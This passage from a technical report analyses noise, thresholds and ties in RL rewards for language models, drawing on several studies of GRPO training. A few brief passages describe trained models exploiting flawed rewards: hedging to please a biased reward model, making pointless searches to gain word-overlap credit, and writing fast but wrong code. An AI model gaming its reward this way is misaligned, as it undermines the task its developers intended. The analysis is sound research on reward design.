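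When Liu and colleagues judged 173 finished programs twice, the correctness verdict changed for ten of them. In seven of those cases, the numerical output was within the permitted tolerance one time and outside it the other, partly because many tasks use fresh test inputs each time. A gate that requires every test to pass is especially vulnerable to such errors. Chambon and colleagues calculate that if the testing service fails in one of every 1,000 executions, 13.9% of attempts with 150 tests will have at least one such failure.

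Averaging over N tests instead reduces the noise. Like repeated timing, it divides independent errors by √N but doesn't reduce any error that the tests share. Suppose a timing error of 3% combines a 2% slowdown or speed-up shared by the whole attempt with an independent error of 2.2% on each test. Averaging over 100 tests reduces the total to 2.01%, and adding more tests would barely reduce it further because the shared 2% remains.

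Averaging over many tests greatly reduces the noise in the percentile scores of Chambon and colleagues. Repeated timings of the same program on the same test varied by 9.1% on average, but the program's percentile, averaged over typically 135 tests, varied by only 2.1 points. A rough calculation shows the effect of averaging. Nearly half of the durations in that experiment lay between 0.080 and 0.108 seconds, and a typical error was 0.010 seconds. If the reference durations for a single test are equally close together, an error of that size moves a program by about 17 percentile points. Averaging over 135 tests divides this by √135, which gives about 1.5 points, not far from the measured 2.1.

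### Raw run time as a reward

The same study offers the most detailed comparison of speed rewards in actual training. Chambon and colleagues started from DeepMind's collection of programming-contest problems and added tests with large inputs, because the original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average. They trained on 1,000 problems where human solutions differed clearly in run time, and held back 302 for evaluation. They used Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and CWM, a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta. Training ran for 10,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

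The main measure, p_τ, is the share of generated programs that are correct and rank among the fastest τ% of human solutions to the same problem. For example, p₅₀ counts correct programs that rank in the faster half, while p₁₀₀ measures correctness alone. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its last column divides p₃₀ by p₁₀₀, which gives the share of correct programs that ranked in the fastest 30%.

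| Reward | p₁₀₀ (%) | p₅₀ (%) | p₃₀ (%) | p₃₀ / p₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 18% |
| Correctness only, with added tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 20% |
| Run time, original tests, linear | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 18% |
| Run time, original tests, logarithmic | 43.2 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 19% |
| Run time, large-input tests, linear | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 25% |
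| Run time, large-input tests, logarithmic | 42.5 | 21.2 | 11.1 | 26% |
| Percentile, collapsed | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 41% |
| Percentile, gated | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 37% |
| Percentile, additive | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 42% |
| Percentile, multitask | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 45% |
| Percentile, speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The run-time rewards gave correct programs more credit for running faster, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale made no clear difference. Based on the variation between repeated runs, two single runs must differ by about 2.0 points in p₁₀₀ or 1.6 points in p₃₀ for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the linear and logarithmic versions never differed by that much. Longer tests helped more, but with them the run-time rewards raised p₃₀ by only 1.6 to 1.8 points over correctness training on the same tests, and correctness fell by about 4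 points.

Chambon and colleagues had considered that a logarithm might help on the short tests by spreading out small run times, but they conclude that the extra resolution mostly turned timing noise into reward noise. The logarithm's slope supports this conclusion. The slope is 1/t at run time t, so the same timing error changes the logarithm more on a shorter test. An error of 0.010 seconds changes it by 0.11 on a test that takes 0.088 seconds, but by only 0.03 on one that takes 0.334 seconds, the average for the large-input tests. Still, the linear reward did no better, so the experiment does not show that the logarithm's extra noise did harm.

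The percentile rewards look far better, but the versions in the table also convert the percentile to pass or fail, based on whether the program ranks in the top 30%. A gated reward that kept the percentile continuous reached a p₃₀ of only 12.7%, so most of the improvement came with the change to pass or fail, which the next section examines. Raw run time also has a drawback besides noise, because without the division by the standard deviation, problems with long run times dominate the update. The study did not add known amounts of timing noise to an otherwise unchanged reward, which would have separated these explanations.

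### Combining correctness with speed

The percentile rewards in the table differ in how they combine correctness and speed. The collapsed reward gives a single pass to programs that are both correct and fast. The gated reward gives every wrong program −1 and correct programs more if they are fast. The additive reward sums separate credits for correctness and speed, so a fast program that gives wrong answers still earns something. Multitask training treats correctness and speed as separate objectives and computes advantages for each separately.

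The additive reward produced 10.4 points fewer correct programs than the collapsed reward, and multitask training produced 15.9 points fewer. Training on speed alone produced no correct programs. These losses are mainly what this report calls scoring distortion, because they are in p₁₀₀, which doesn't rank programs by speed, and rewarding fast but wrong code would cause them even with a perfect timer.

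The last column of the table supports this. Among correct programs, 42% were in the top 30% for speed after additive training, compared with 41% after collapsed training. The model learned to write fast code about equally well from both rewards, but it wrote incorrect code more often with the additive reward. The comparison is not exact, because a model that solves fewer problems may be solving easier ones. The run-time rewards reduced correctness less, but at most 26% of the correct programs were fast, so in those runs the model did not learn the speed signal.

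The results for CWM also suggest that distortion is the problem with adding the credits. CWM's p₃₀ was 31.0% with the additive reward and 30.9% with the collapsed reward, and its correctness was only 1.9 points lower with the additive reward. Chambon and colleagues used the same timing system for both models, so timer noise is unlikely to explain why the smaller model's loss was much larger. A likelier reason is that CWM makes fewer mistakes, so it produces fewer fast but wrong programs for the additive reward to reinforce.

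## Does turning scores into steps add noise or remove it?

A pass mark hides the grading noise in some attempts and magnifies it in others, depending on how far each attempt's true score lies from the mark. Suppose a grader's measurements have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A measured score of 0.50 or more earns a reward of 1, and anything lower earns 0. Then

probability of passing = Φ((true score − pass mark) / standard deviation of the error)

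where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. An attempt worth 0.49 lies half a standard deviation below the mark, so it passes 31% of the time. With a pass probability of p, the reward's variance is p(1−p), or 0.21 here. Without the pass mark, the variance would be 0.02², or 0.0004. An attempt worth 0.40 lies five standard deviations below the mark and passes less than once in a million scorings, so its reward has practically no noise.

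The jump from 0.0004 to 0.21 exaggerates the damage, because a pass mark also enlarges the real differences between attempts on opposite sides of it. A fairer measure is the share of the variance within a group that comes from the grader. In the first section's group of eight programs, that share was about 9% when the reward was the fraction of time saved. The table shows how often each program would pass if the grader instead required a saving of 10% or 20%, with the same 3% timing error.

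| Attempt | True run time (s) | Passes at 10% saved | Passes at 20% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 96 | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 95 | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 94 | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 92 | 23% | 0% |
| 6 | 90 | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 85 | 97% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

With the pass mark at 10%, noise makes up about 32% of the variance. In the timings from the first section, attempt 5 measured 90 seconds and would pass, while attempt 6 measured 93 seconds and would fail, although attempt 6 is actually the faster program. With the mark at 20%, noise falls to about 3% of the variance, because no program is close to 80 seconds. But attempt 7, which saves 15%, then almost always gets the same reward as attempt 1, which saves 2%.

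One benefit of noise near a pass mark is that it can separate attempts that would otherwise get the same score. With a perfect timer and a mark at 10%, attempts 3 and 5 would both score 0 every time. With the noisy timer, attempt 5 passes about six times as often as attempt 3, so over many training steps the model gets some credit for the difference. Engineers use the same effect, called dithering, when they digitise sound. They add a little noise before rounding so that the average of the rounded values keeps information that rounding alone would destroy.

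Using more steps makes the reward change less when error pushes a score across a boundary, but it also creates more boundaries. If true scores are spread evenly over many steps, rounding the measured score never lowers the average noise. When the steps are several times wider than the error's standard deviation, the average noise variance is about 0.56 × standard deviation × step width. For a standard deviation of 0.02 and steps of 0.1, that is 0.0011, nearly three times the variance of 0.0004 before rounding. Steps can therefore reduce noise only if the attempts' true scores cluster away from the boundaries.

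GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can remove even the benefit of smaller flips, because it cancels the width of the steps.

### What steps discard

The drawback of turning scores into steps is easiest to see when the grader adds no noise. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score was the area where the drawn and correct boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. One version of the reward kept this score continuous, and two others converted it to pass or fail, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with 0.75.

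On the easiest test, which required an overlap of 0.5, all versions succeeded about 78% of the time. On tests stricter than their pass mark, the pass-or-fail versions did worse than the continuous one. Sampling more attempts per task did not help, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one earned the same reward. The continuous version also used a different training algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but lost information would produce this pattern of losses above each pass mark.

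Merging steps can also remove the only difference in reward between failed attempts. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gave half a point to repairs that ran but did not fully fix the program, and these half points made up about 30% of the rewards. When a pass-or-fail reward scored these repairs as 0, the share of repairs that compiled dropped from 87.8% to 84.3% during the comparison, and the share of successful edits from 79.1% to 71.7%.

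A drawback of adding a middle step is that training can encourage a failed attempt if it scores above its group's average. *CoRPO* (2025) used four reward levels to train a model that judges which of two answers is correct. One wrong judgment scored −1 in a group that averaged −1.125, so its advantage was positive and training encouraged it. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of the attempts were failures with positive advantages. This can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward, because every failure scores at or below the group average.

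Sometimes the number of steps hardly matters. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) compared rewards with 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels for a model with 3 billion parameters that locates items on a computer screen. Average accuracy on three benchmarks ranged only from 64.8% to 65.2%, and the 8-level reward had the lowest average.

### Equal answers with unequal rewards

A reward model usually gives the same text the same score each time, so steps have little grading noise to remove. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) still recommend steps, because many requests have several equally good answers and a continuous reward model ranks them anyway. They call this oversensitivity.

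For example, Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, scored answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

Benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether a good answer outscores a bad one, so they miss much of this problem. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore propose two measures:

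discriminative ability = probability that reward(a) > reward(b) + ε, if a is better than b

specificity = probability that reward(a) and reward(b) differ by at most ε, if a and b are equally good

Here ε is a tolerance, and smaller differences count as ties. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

The theory assumes that true quality comes in classes, such as right and wrong, whose average rewards differ by s. Within a class, rewards are spread evenly up to s/2 on either side of the average. The rewards of different classes therefore never overlap, and the reward model always ranks a better answer above a worse one. But at zero tolerance its specificity is 0, because two equally good answers almost never get identical rewards.

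A tolerance helps only partly. With ε measured in units of s, specificity rises to ε(2−ε), while discriminative ability between neighbouring classes falls to 1 − ε²/2. Their average peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3. With two classes, a pass mark midway between them makes both measures equal to 1. If the mark is at the centre of a class, equal answers in that class pass or fail at random, so two of them get different rewards half of the time.

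The result is less clear-cut when the classes overlap. If the deviations are normally distributed and ρ is s divided by their standard deviation, a midpoint pass mark has

discriminative ability = Φ(ρ/2)²

specificity = 1 − 2 × Φ(ρ/2) × Φ(−ρ/2)

At ρ = 4, the pass mark ranks about 96% of unequal pairs correctly and ties about 96% of equal pairs. The raw reward ranks 99.8% of unequal pairs correctly, but never ties two equal answers at zero tolerance. At ρ = 1, the pass mark ranks only 48% of unequal pairs correctly, ties 43% and reverses the rest, while the raw reward ranks 76% correctly and reverses 24%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the pass mark has the higher average of the two measures for every ρ and every tolerance below s. That average gives equal weight to missing a real difference and showing a false one. A developer whose attempts are rarely equal in quality would weight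 these two errors differently.

### Reward clustering

In practice nobody knows where the classes lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each group of answers. Their method, reward clustering, has three steps:

1. Score each answer four times with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the reward model's internal signals on each pass. The spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
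2. For every pair of answers, calculate the probability that their rewards lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other. Put answers into the same cluster only if this probability exceeds a chosen limit for every pair in the cluster.
3. Rank the clusters by average reward and use the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on as the new rewards.

The boundaries therefore tend to fall in gaps between scores. But when scores are spread evenly without gaps, the method still has to place boundaries somewhere. The researchers chose Δ and the limit using 13 handwritten prompts. In training, clustering made the average run 15% longer.

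They first tested four reward models on RewardBench 2 benchmark questions that have several right answers. The table shows discriminative ability and specificity in percent, with a tolerance of 10% of each question's spread of scores. "Median" is a simple pass mark at the median score.

| Reward model | Raw | Clustered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 | 67.6 / 60.4 |
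| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 85.4 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 58.7 |

Clustering improved the average of the two measures for all four models, though it lowered GRM's discriminative ability by 14 points. Using the median as the pass mark made the average worse than the raw reward in every case. A median splits the answers in half whether or not half of them are good, so it often separates answers that belong to the same class. Averaging four dropout scores without forming clusters did not improve on the raw reward, which suggests that the unequal scores come mostly from consistent biases in the reward model rather than random error.

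A second experiment tested whether training exploits such preferences. The researchers built reward models that mainly favoured following instructions but also slightly favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the training pairs favoured hedging, a model trained on the raw reward filled its answers with such words and became worse at the task. Clustering limited the hedging and preserved task performance over three runs.

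The largest experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and the same four reward models. It used eight attempts per prompt, two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and three seeds per setting. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks, and the researchers count the other 14 as unchanged.

Some of the differences behind this count are large. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training with ArmoRM and the stronger penalty led to 20.8% accuracy with raw rewards and 45.1% with clustering. Llama had scored 47.2% before training, so clustering mainly prevented a larger drop. With Skywork V2 and the same penalty, clustering lowered average accuracy from 51.6% to 33.4%. The researchers do not count this as a regression, because one failed run raised the standard deviation to 28 points. They note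 that raw rewards also caused such failures. Three seeds are too few to show whether clustering makes these failures rarer with a given reward model.

### Continuous, bucketed and pass-or-fail speed rewards

Run times are a harder test of turning scores into steps, because programs can differ in speed by any amount. Chambon and colleagues compared three forms of their percentile reward: the continuous percentile, the percentile sorted into a few buckets, and pass or fail based on whether the program was in the fastest 30%. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

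| Reward | p₁₀₀ (%) | p₅₀ (%) | p₃₀ (%) | p₁₀ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, continuous | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| Gated, bucketed | 47.1 | 27.5 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| Gated, pass or fail | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| Collapsed, bucketed | 45.6 | 30.1 | 18.6 | 5.7 |
| Collapsed, pass or fail | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |

Programs were faster when the reward had fewer steps, even at p₁₀, although the pass-or-fail reward gives no extra credit for moving from the top 30% to the top 10%. Chambon and colleagues believe that stepped rewards work better than the continuous reward because the steps filter out part of the timing noise before it reaches the gradient.

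The evidence for this explanation is weak. Repeated measurement moved the percentile by only about 3 points. If correct programs were spread evenly over all percentiles, this error would make up about 1% of the variance of the continuous percentile, but about 8% of the variance of a pass-or-fail reward with its threshold at the 30th percentile. By this estimate, the pass-or-fail reward was noisier, even though it worked best. Buckets could still filter noise if programs clustered between the boundaries, but the study does not show that they did.

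A simpler explanation is that steps gave speed more weight. Suppose two correct programs rank at the 20th and 40th percentiles. The continuous reward separates them by a fifth of its range, while the pass-or-fail reward separates them by the whole speed bonus. The weight of speed can also explain what happened when the researchers shrank the range of the continuous reward for correct programs from 0–1 to 0.33–1 and then to 0.5–1. p₃₀ fell from 12.7% to 10.7% and then 10.4%, close to the 9.3% from rewarding correctness alone. Noise can't explain that decline, because shrinking the range reduces real speed differences and timing errors in the same proportion. It does reduce the weight of speed, because these runs did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

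The advantage of buckets over the continuous reward is also uncertain. In the study's wider comparison, a gated, bucketed reward reached a p₃₀ of 15.5% when based on a program's place on the overall leaderboard, and 13.8% when based on its average rank across tests. These results are 2.8 and 1.1 points above the continuous reward, and chance alone could explain a difference of up to about 1.6 points. The gated pass-or-fail reward beat the continuous reward by 5.1 points, which is well beyond that. But when correctness and speed were separate objectives, buckets did better than pass or fail, with a p₃₀ of 16.0% compared with 13.6%.

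The position of the pass mark mattered more than the number of steps. With the collapsed reward, setting the mark at the fastest 80% gave a p₃₀ of 11.7%, compared with 18.4% at the fastest 50% and 19.1% at the fastest 30%. The 80% mark is the easiest to pass, so it gives little incentive to make a passing program faster.

*CUDA Agent* adds one point to a program's reward only if the program is more than 5% faster than a standard version. This keeps the threshold away from the standard version's speed, where many attempts probably cluster. If the timing error were 3%, half of the programs running at that speed would pass by luck with a threshold set exactly there, compared with about 5% under the 5% margin. *CUDA Agent* also averages repeated timings, which lowers the error. *CUDA-L1* (2025) uses much finer steps. It rounds speedups toward 1 to two decimals, so 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992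 becomes 1.00. Steps of 0.01 stop tiny fluctuations around 1 from earning a reward, but they do almost nothing against an error of 3%.

### Adding noise to exact rewards

In *ReDit* (short for "reward dithering"), Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead add random noise to rewards that have none. They worked mainly on mathematics, where a program checks the answers and rewards take only a few values. If all attempts in a group get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A rare success among failures gets a large advantage, which can cause a sudden, large update. They recorded both near-zero and very large gradients during ordinary GRPO training.

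To fix this, they add an independent random number to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages. The number comes from a uniform distribution between −0.05 and 0.05, or from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Attempts with equal scores then get slightly different rewards, so no group has tied rewards.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and Geometry3K contains geometry problems with diagrams.

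| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.91 | 39.00 | 40.43 |
| GRPO | 89.07 | 48.01 | 43.10 |
| GRPO with uniform noise | 90.46 | 51.96 | 44.36 |
| GRPO with normal noise | 90.76 | 52.55 | 44.67 |

Wei and colleagues report that 1,000 steps with noise gave better results than 9,000 steps without it. On GSM8K, noise also helped four Llama and Mistral models, and it improved results by 1.6 to 1.8 points with three other training algorithms. The Llama and Mistral results matter because, as they note, earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models. The accuracy tables give one figure per setting and no spread across seeds, so gains of one or two points are hard to judge.

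Noise in a range of ±0.05 worked best, ±0.01 helped little, and ±0.5 could hurt. When a reward model supplied continuous scores instead, adding noise made no visible difference.

The theory behind the method is less convincing than the results. Wei and colleagues prove that zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged and increases the gradient's variance. They then use a theorem by other researchers that gives a minimum training time, which shrinks as reward variance grows. Adding noise therefore lowers the minimum, but this doesn't mean that training actually gets faster, and by their own proof the noise doesn't change the average direction of training.

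If eight attempts are all correct, their rewards differ only by the added noise, which GRPO's division enlarges to full-size advantages, as it does with timing errors. Noise of ±0.01 and ±0.05 should therefore have nearly the same effect in such groups. In groups with both passes and fails, either amount is small compared with the real differences. This calculation doesn't explain why ±0.05 worked clearly better than ±0.01. Either the difference was partly chance, or the noise has an effect that the theory leaves out.

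*ReDit* also differs from dithering in sound recording because it adds noise after the score has become a step, when differences within the step have been lost. If one failed solution contains a small slip and another is nonsense, both score 0, and either is equally likely to score higher once the noise is added.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) presents a later method whose noise does depend on what the model wrote. A language-model judge scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and at each training step the method ignores a random part of the list, the same part for every attempt in the group. Suppose two answers each meet seven of ten criteria, but not the same seven. Their full scores tie, but their scores on the criteria that are kept can differ, and this reflects a real difference in which criteria they meet. If both meet the same criteria, they stay tied.

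### Do the findings conflict?

The two approaches differ most in how they treat a group of equally good attempts. Reward clustering is meant to give them all the same reward, so that the group has no effect, while *ReDit* gives them different rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance is useful only between answers of different quality and is harmful between answers of equal quality. Wei and colleagues treat added variance as helpful in itself.

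Distinguishing random error from distortion resolves much of the disagreement. A reward model that scores hedged answers too high does so at every step, so the effect accumulates and the model being trained learns to hedge. The noise in *ReDit* is new each time and favours no kind of answer, so its effects partly cancel. This explains how clustering can help with reward models while added noise does little harm in mathematics. It does not explain why added noise should improve accuracy, a claim that rests mainly on the experiments in *ReDit*.

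Whether steps suit a task depends first on whether its attempts fall into distinct classes of quality. The answer to a sum is either right or wrong, so scoring it pass or fail loses nothing. Run times may or may not form classes. If some attempts replace a slow algorithm and finish in about 30 seconds while the others stay near 95, a pass mark at 60 seconds separates the two groups with almost no noise. If all attempts make small improvements and finish between 85 and 98 seconds, they don't form classes, and with any pass mark in that range, timing errors will flip some attempts between pass and fail.

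The choice also depends on whether pass-or-fail rewards would leave whole groups tied. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, recommends pass-or-fail rewards when groups contain both passes and fails, and partial credit when they do not. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a question-answering model got credit only for exact matches with the reference answer, and this part of its reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. Giving credit for overlapping words raised it to 0.23 by the fifth step. Random noise would also have broken the ties, but the differences in reward would not have reflected which answers were closer to the reference.

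Partial credit helps only if it measures the right thing. In *What Broke & Why*, rewarding a search agent only for word overlap eliminated tied groups, but the agent learned to make many pointless searches and its training collapsed.

These conditions can change during a run, because the attempts improve while the pass mark stays fixed. A pass mark of 20% saved produces little noise while most programs save 5%. Once the model's typical program saves 20%, the mark lies in the middle of the group, and small timing errors decide which attempts pass.

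## What happens when most attempts score zero?

If no attempt in a group reaches the pass mark, all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This happens often on hard tasks, because most scoring formulas have a floor at zero and very different failures end up there. Suppose a rewritten program earns the fraction of time it saves if it passes every test, and zero otherwise. Each of these attempts then scores zero:

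- a program that takes 60 seconds but fails one test out of 150
- a program that does not compile
- a correct, fast program saved under the wrong file name
- a correct program that takes 130 seconds
- an attempt that hit the time limit before the model submitted anything
- a correct, fast program whose timing machine crashed

The first program may need only one more line of code and the second may need a complete rewrite, but both get zero. Re-scoring the first four would give zero again, so any error in those zeros is scoring distortion. The crash is grading noise, because timing the program again on a working machine would give a high reward. The time limit could be either, depending on whether the model or the machine was slow.

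### How often a group ties

Let p be the probability that one attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

probability of a tied group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | Tied groups, G = 8 | Tied groups, G = 32 | Mixed groups with only one pass, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% | 83% |
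| 0.10 | 43% | 3% | 67% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0% | 3% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with a pass rate of 95% ties as often as one with 5%.

With ties, the undivided update is still correct on average, but it comes from only a few groups, so it varies more from step to step. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), which proposes a way to draw more varied attempts, describes this as a smaller effective sample. At a pass rate of 1%, only about 8 groups in 100 contribute to the update, and nearly all of those contain a single pass.

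When most attempts fail, a grader that wrongly passes a few does far more damage than it would on easier tasks. If it passes 1% of wrong attempts and the model succeeds half of the time, about 1% of all passes are false. At a true success rate of 5%, 16% of passes are false, and at 1%, half are. On a task that the model never solves, the one pass in every mixed group is a grading error, and GRPO gives it an advantage about seven times as large as each failure's. False fails matter less here, since wrongly failing 1% of correct attempts removes only 1% of the true passes.

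### Measured rates

The average pass rate of a training set is a poor guide to how often groups tie. If half of the tasks have a pass rate of 5% and the other half 95%, the average is 50%, but 66% of groups of eight will tie, compared with 0.8% if every task had a pass rate of 50%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that differences in difficulty can only raise the tie rate above what the average pass rate predicts.

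They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with four attempts per group. Of the 800 groups logged in one run, 69% tied, with every attempt failing in 55% of the groups and every attempt passing in 14%. The formula would predict ties in 32% of groups if every problem had the model's initial pass rate of about 25%.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, found tied scores in 58.8% of 16,882 steps when they trained on MATH with groups of eight attempts. The rate rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. It includes groups where every attempt passed as well as groups where every attempt failed, so the rise may come partly from problems the model had mastered.

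In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme figures. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the heart, and a language-model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it advised calling emergency services. They then applied eight scoring formulas to the judge's verdicts on 6,000 answers from training. An all-or-nothing formula gave a reward above zero to only 21 answers, or 0.35%, while several graded formulas did so for 62%. One answer that scored zero under the all-or-nothing formula had earned 92% of the available points. The answers came in groups of six, so under that formula all six would have tied at zero in at least 979 of the 1,000 groups.

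### Clipping at zero

A floor behaves differently when scores are continuous and many attempts lie close to it. In Accelerate Bench, the benchmark of scientific programs, the reward for a correct program is

reward = max(0, 1 − T/B)

where T is its run time and B the original program's. The max replaces every negative value with zero. Suppose a correct rewrite saves no time, and measurement error gives its unclipped reward a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ. Half of the readings are negative and become zero. The other half average 0.80σ, so the overall average is 0.40σ. The exact results are

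average reward = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

variance of the reward = σ² × (1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 0.34σ²

Clipping therefore removes about two thirds of the noise variance, but it also gives a useless rewrite a small reward on average (0.012 when σ = 0.03).

The table extends the calculation to rewrites that are slightly faster or slower than the original, again with σ = 0.03. The last column shows how much of a further small improvement reaches the average reward.

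| True fraction of time saved | Average reward | Standard deviation of the noise | Improvement that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 2% |
| −0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | 16% |
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 84% |
| 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 98% |

A floor can therefore lower the variance of the reward rather than raise it. Here it reduces both the noise and the signal, but the signal more. For a rewrite that saves nothing, the floor keeps 50% of an improvement and 58% of the noise's standard deviation. For a rewrite with a saving of −0.03, it keeps 16% and 26%.

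The remaining noise can still reward slower code. Suppose all eight rewrites in a group are 3% slower than the original. Each has about a one-in-six chance of being measured as faster, so about three quarters of such groups contain at least one false gain. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges those small gains to full-size advantages.

Liu and colleagues measured the bias by grading each of their 32 unmodified programs as if it were a submission. The average reward was 0.40% instead of zero. Without the clip, which counts any slowdown as zero, the speedups they list would average about −0.7%. Fourteen programs appeared to run faster, by at most 1.7%. Three others appeared to run 6 to 8% slower, and those three account for nearly all of the negative average.

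A bias of 0.40 points hardly affects the benchmark, where agents score between 25.5% and 67.4%. It would matter more early in training, when most rewrites save little or nothing.

### Ceilings

When all attempts earn the maximum score, they cause the same problem as when they all score zero. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. During training, the logged reward reached its maximum of 2.75, and the share of tied groups reached 100%. The trained model still answered only 75.4% of the test questions correctly.

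Models that learn to call software tools also often succeed on every attempt at a task. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that only about 20% of tasks produced attempts with different rewards. In many of the others, every attempt earned the maximum. If all attempts at a task succeeded in one pass through the training set, the chance that all would succeed in the next was above 80% for single requests and above 90% for conversations.

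The fraction of time saved approaches its maximum more gradually. A 10× speedup earns 0.90 and a 100× speedup earns 0.99, and a timer with a 3% error can still easily separate the two programs. But without division by the group's standard deviation, going from 10× to 100× has less weight than going from no speedup to 1.1×.

### Resampling tied groups

The most common remedy is to replace tied groups. DAPO, a training method published in March 2025, introduced this as dynamic sampling. The algorithm discards every group in which all attempts passed or all failed, then tries more tasks until mixed groups fill the batch. The benefit comes from the mixed groups that replace the tied ones.

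The price is extra generation. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the expected number of attempts for each mixed group:

attempts per mixed group = G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

With groups of eight, it takes an average of 14 attempts to get a group with at least one success at a pass rate of 10%, 24 at 5% and 104 at 1%. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws 12 candidate tasks for every place in the batch and makes 16 attempts at each, or 192 attempts per place. It reduces the waste by scoring all of them before the compute-heavy calculations that precede the weight update.

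The evidence is mixed on whether the extra attempts are worthwhile. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to judge image quality, and 15.75% of its groups tied under GRPO. Resampling cut this to zero and improved the correlation with reference ratings by 0.006 to 0.008, but it needed 87% more attempts and about 40% more training time. The final system used plain GRPO.

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse outcome from resampling. On competition mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, resampling generated about three batches for every one it used. The resulting model solved 63.6% of test problems in at least one of 16 tries, compared with 66.4% after ordinary GRPO. Both were baselines for the paper's own method. Liu, Qian and colleagues also found that resampling significantly increased training time. They instead skipped tasks that the model had recently solved in every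 attempt, and updated the weights using only the attempts with the most contrasting rewards. Together, these changes made training 1.7 times faster on single requests and 2.6 times faster on conversations.

Resampling doesn't remove noise. A false pass makes a group mixed just as a true pass does, so the filter keeps both groups. With continuous scores, the filter may not remove any groups. *ReToolSQL* keeps a group if the standard deviation of its rewards is at least 0.000001. That works for pass-or-fail rewards, but a group of eight equally fast programs timed with a 3% error would be kept every time.

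### Larger groups

Making more attempts at the same task also produces more mixed groups. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate that at a pass rate of 5%, the chance of a mixed group rises from 34% with 8 attempts to 81% with 32. For hard tasks, they estimate the group size needed for a chosen chance τ of a mixed group as

G ≈ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

An 80% chance takes about 32 attempts at a pass rate of 5%, but about 160 at 1%.

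They argue that earlier researchers found the hardest tasks harmful and dropped them only because those researchers used groups that were too small. Their 14-billion-parameter model gained more than 50 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone and web applications, using only all-or-nothing rewards. Their method also changed other parts of training, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so this gain does not measure the effect of group size alone.

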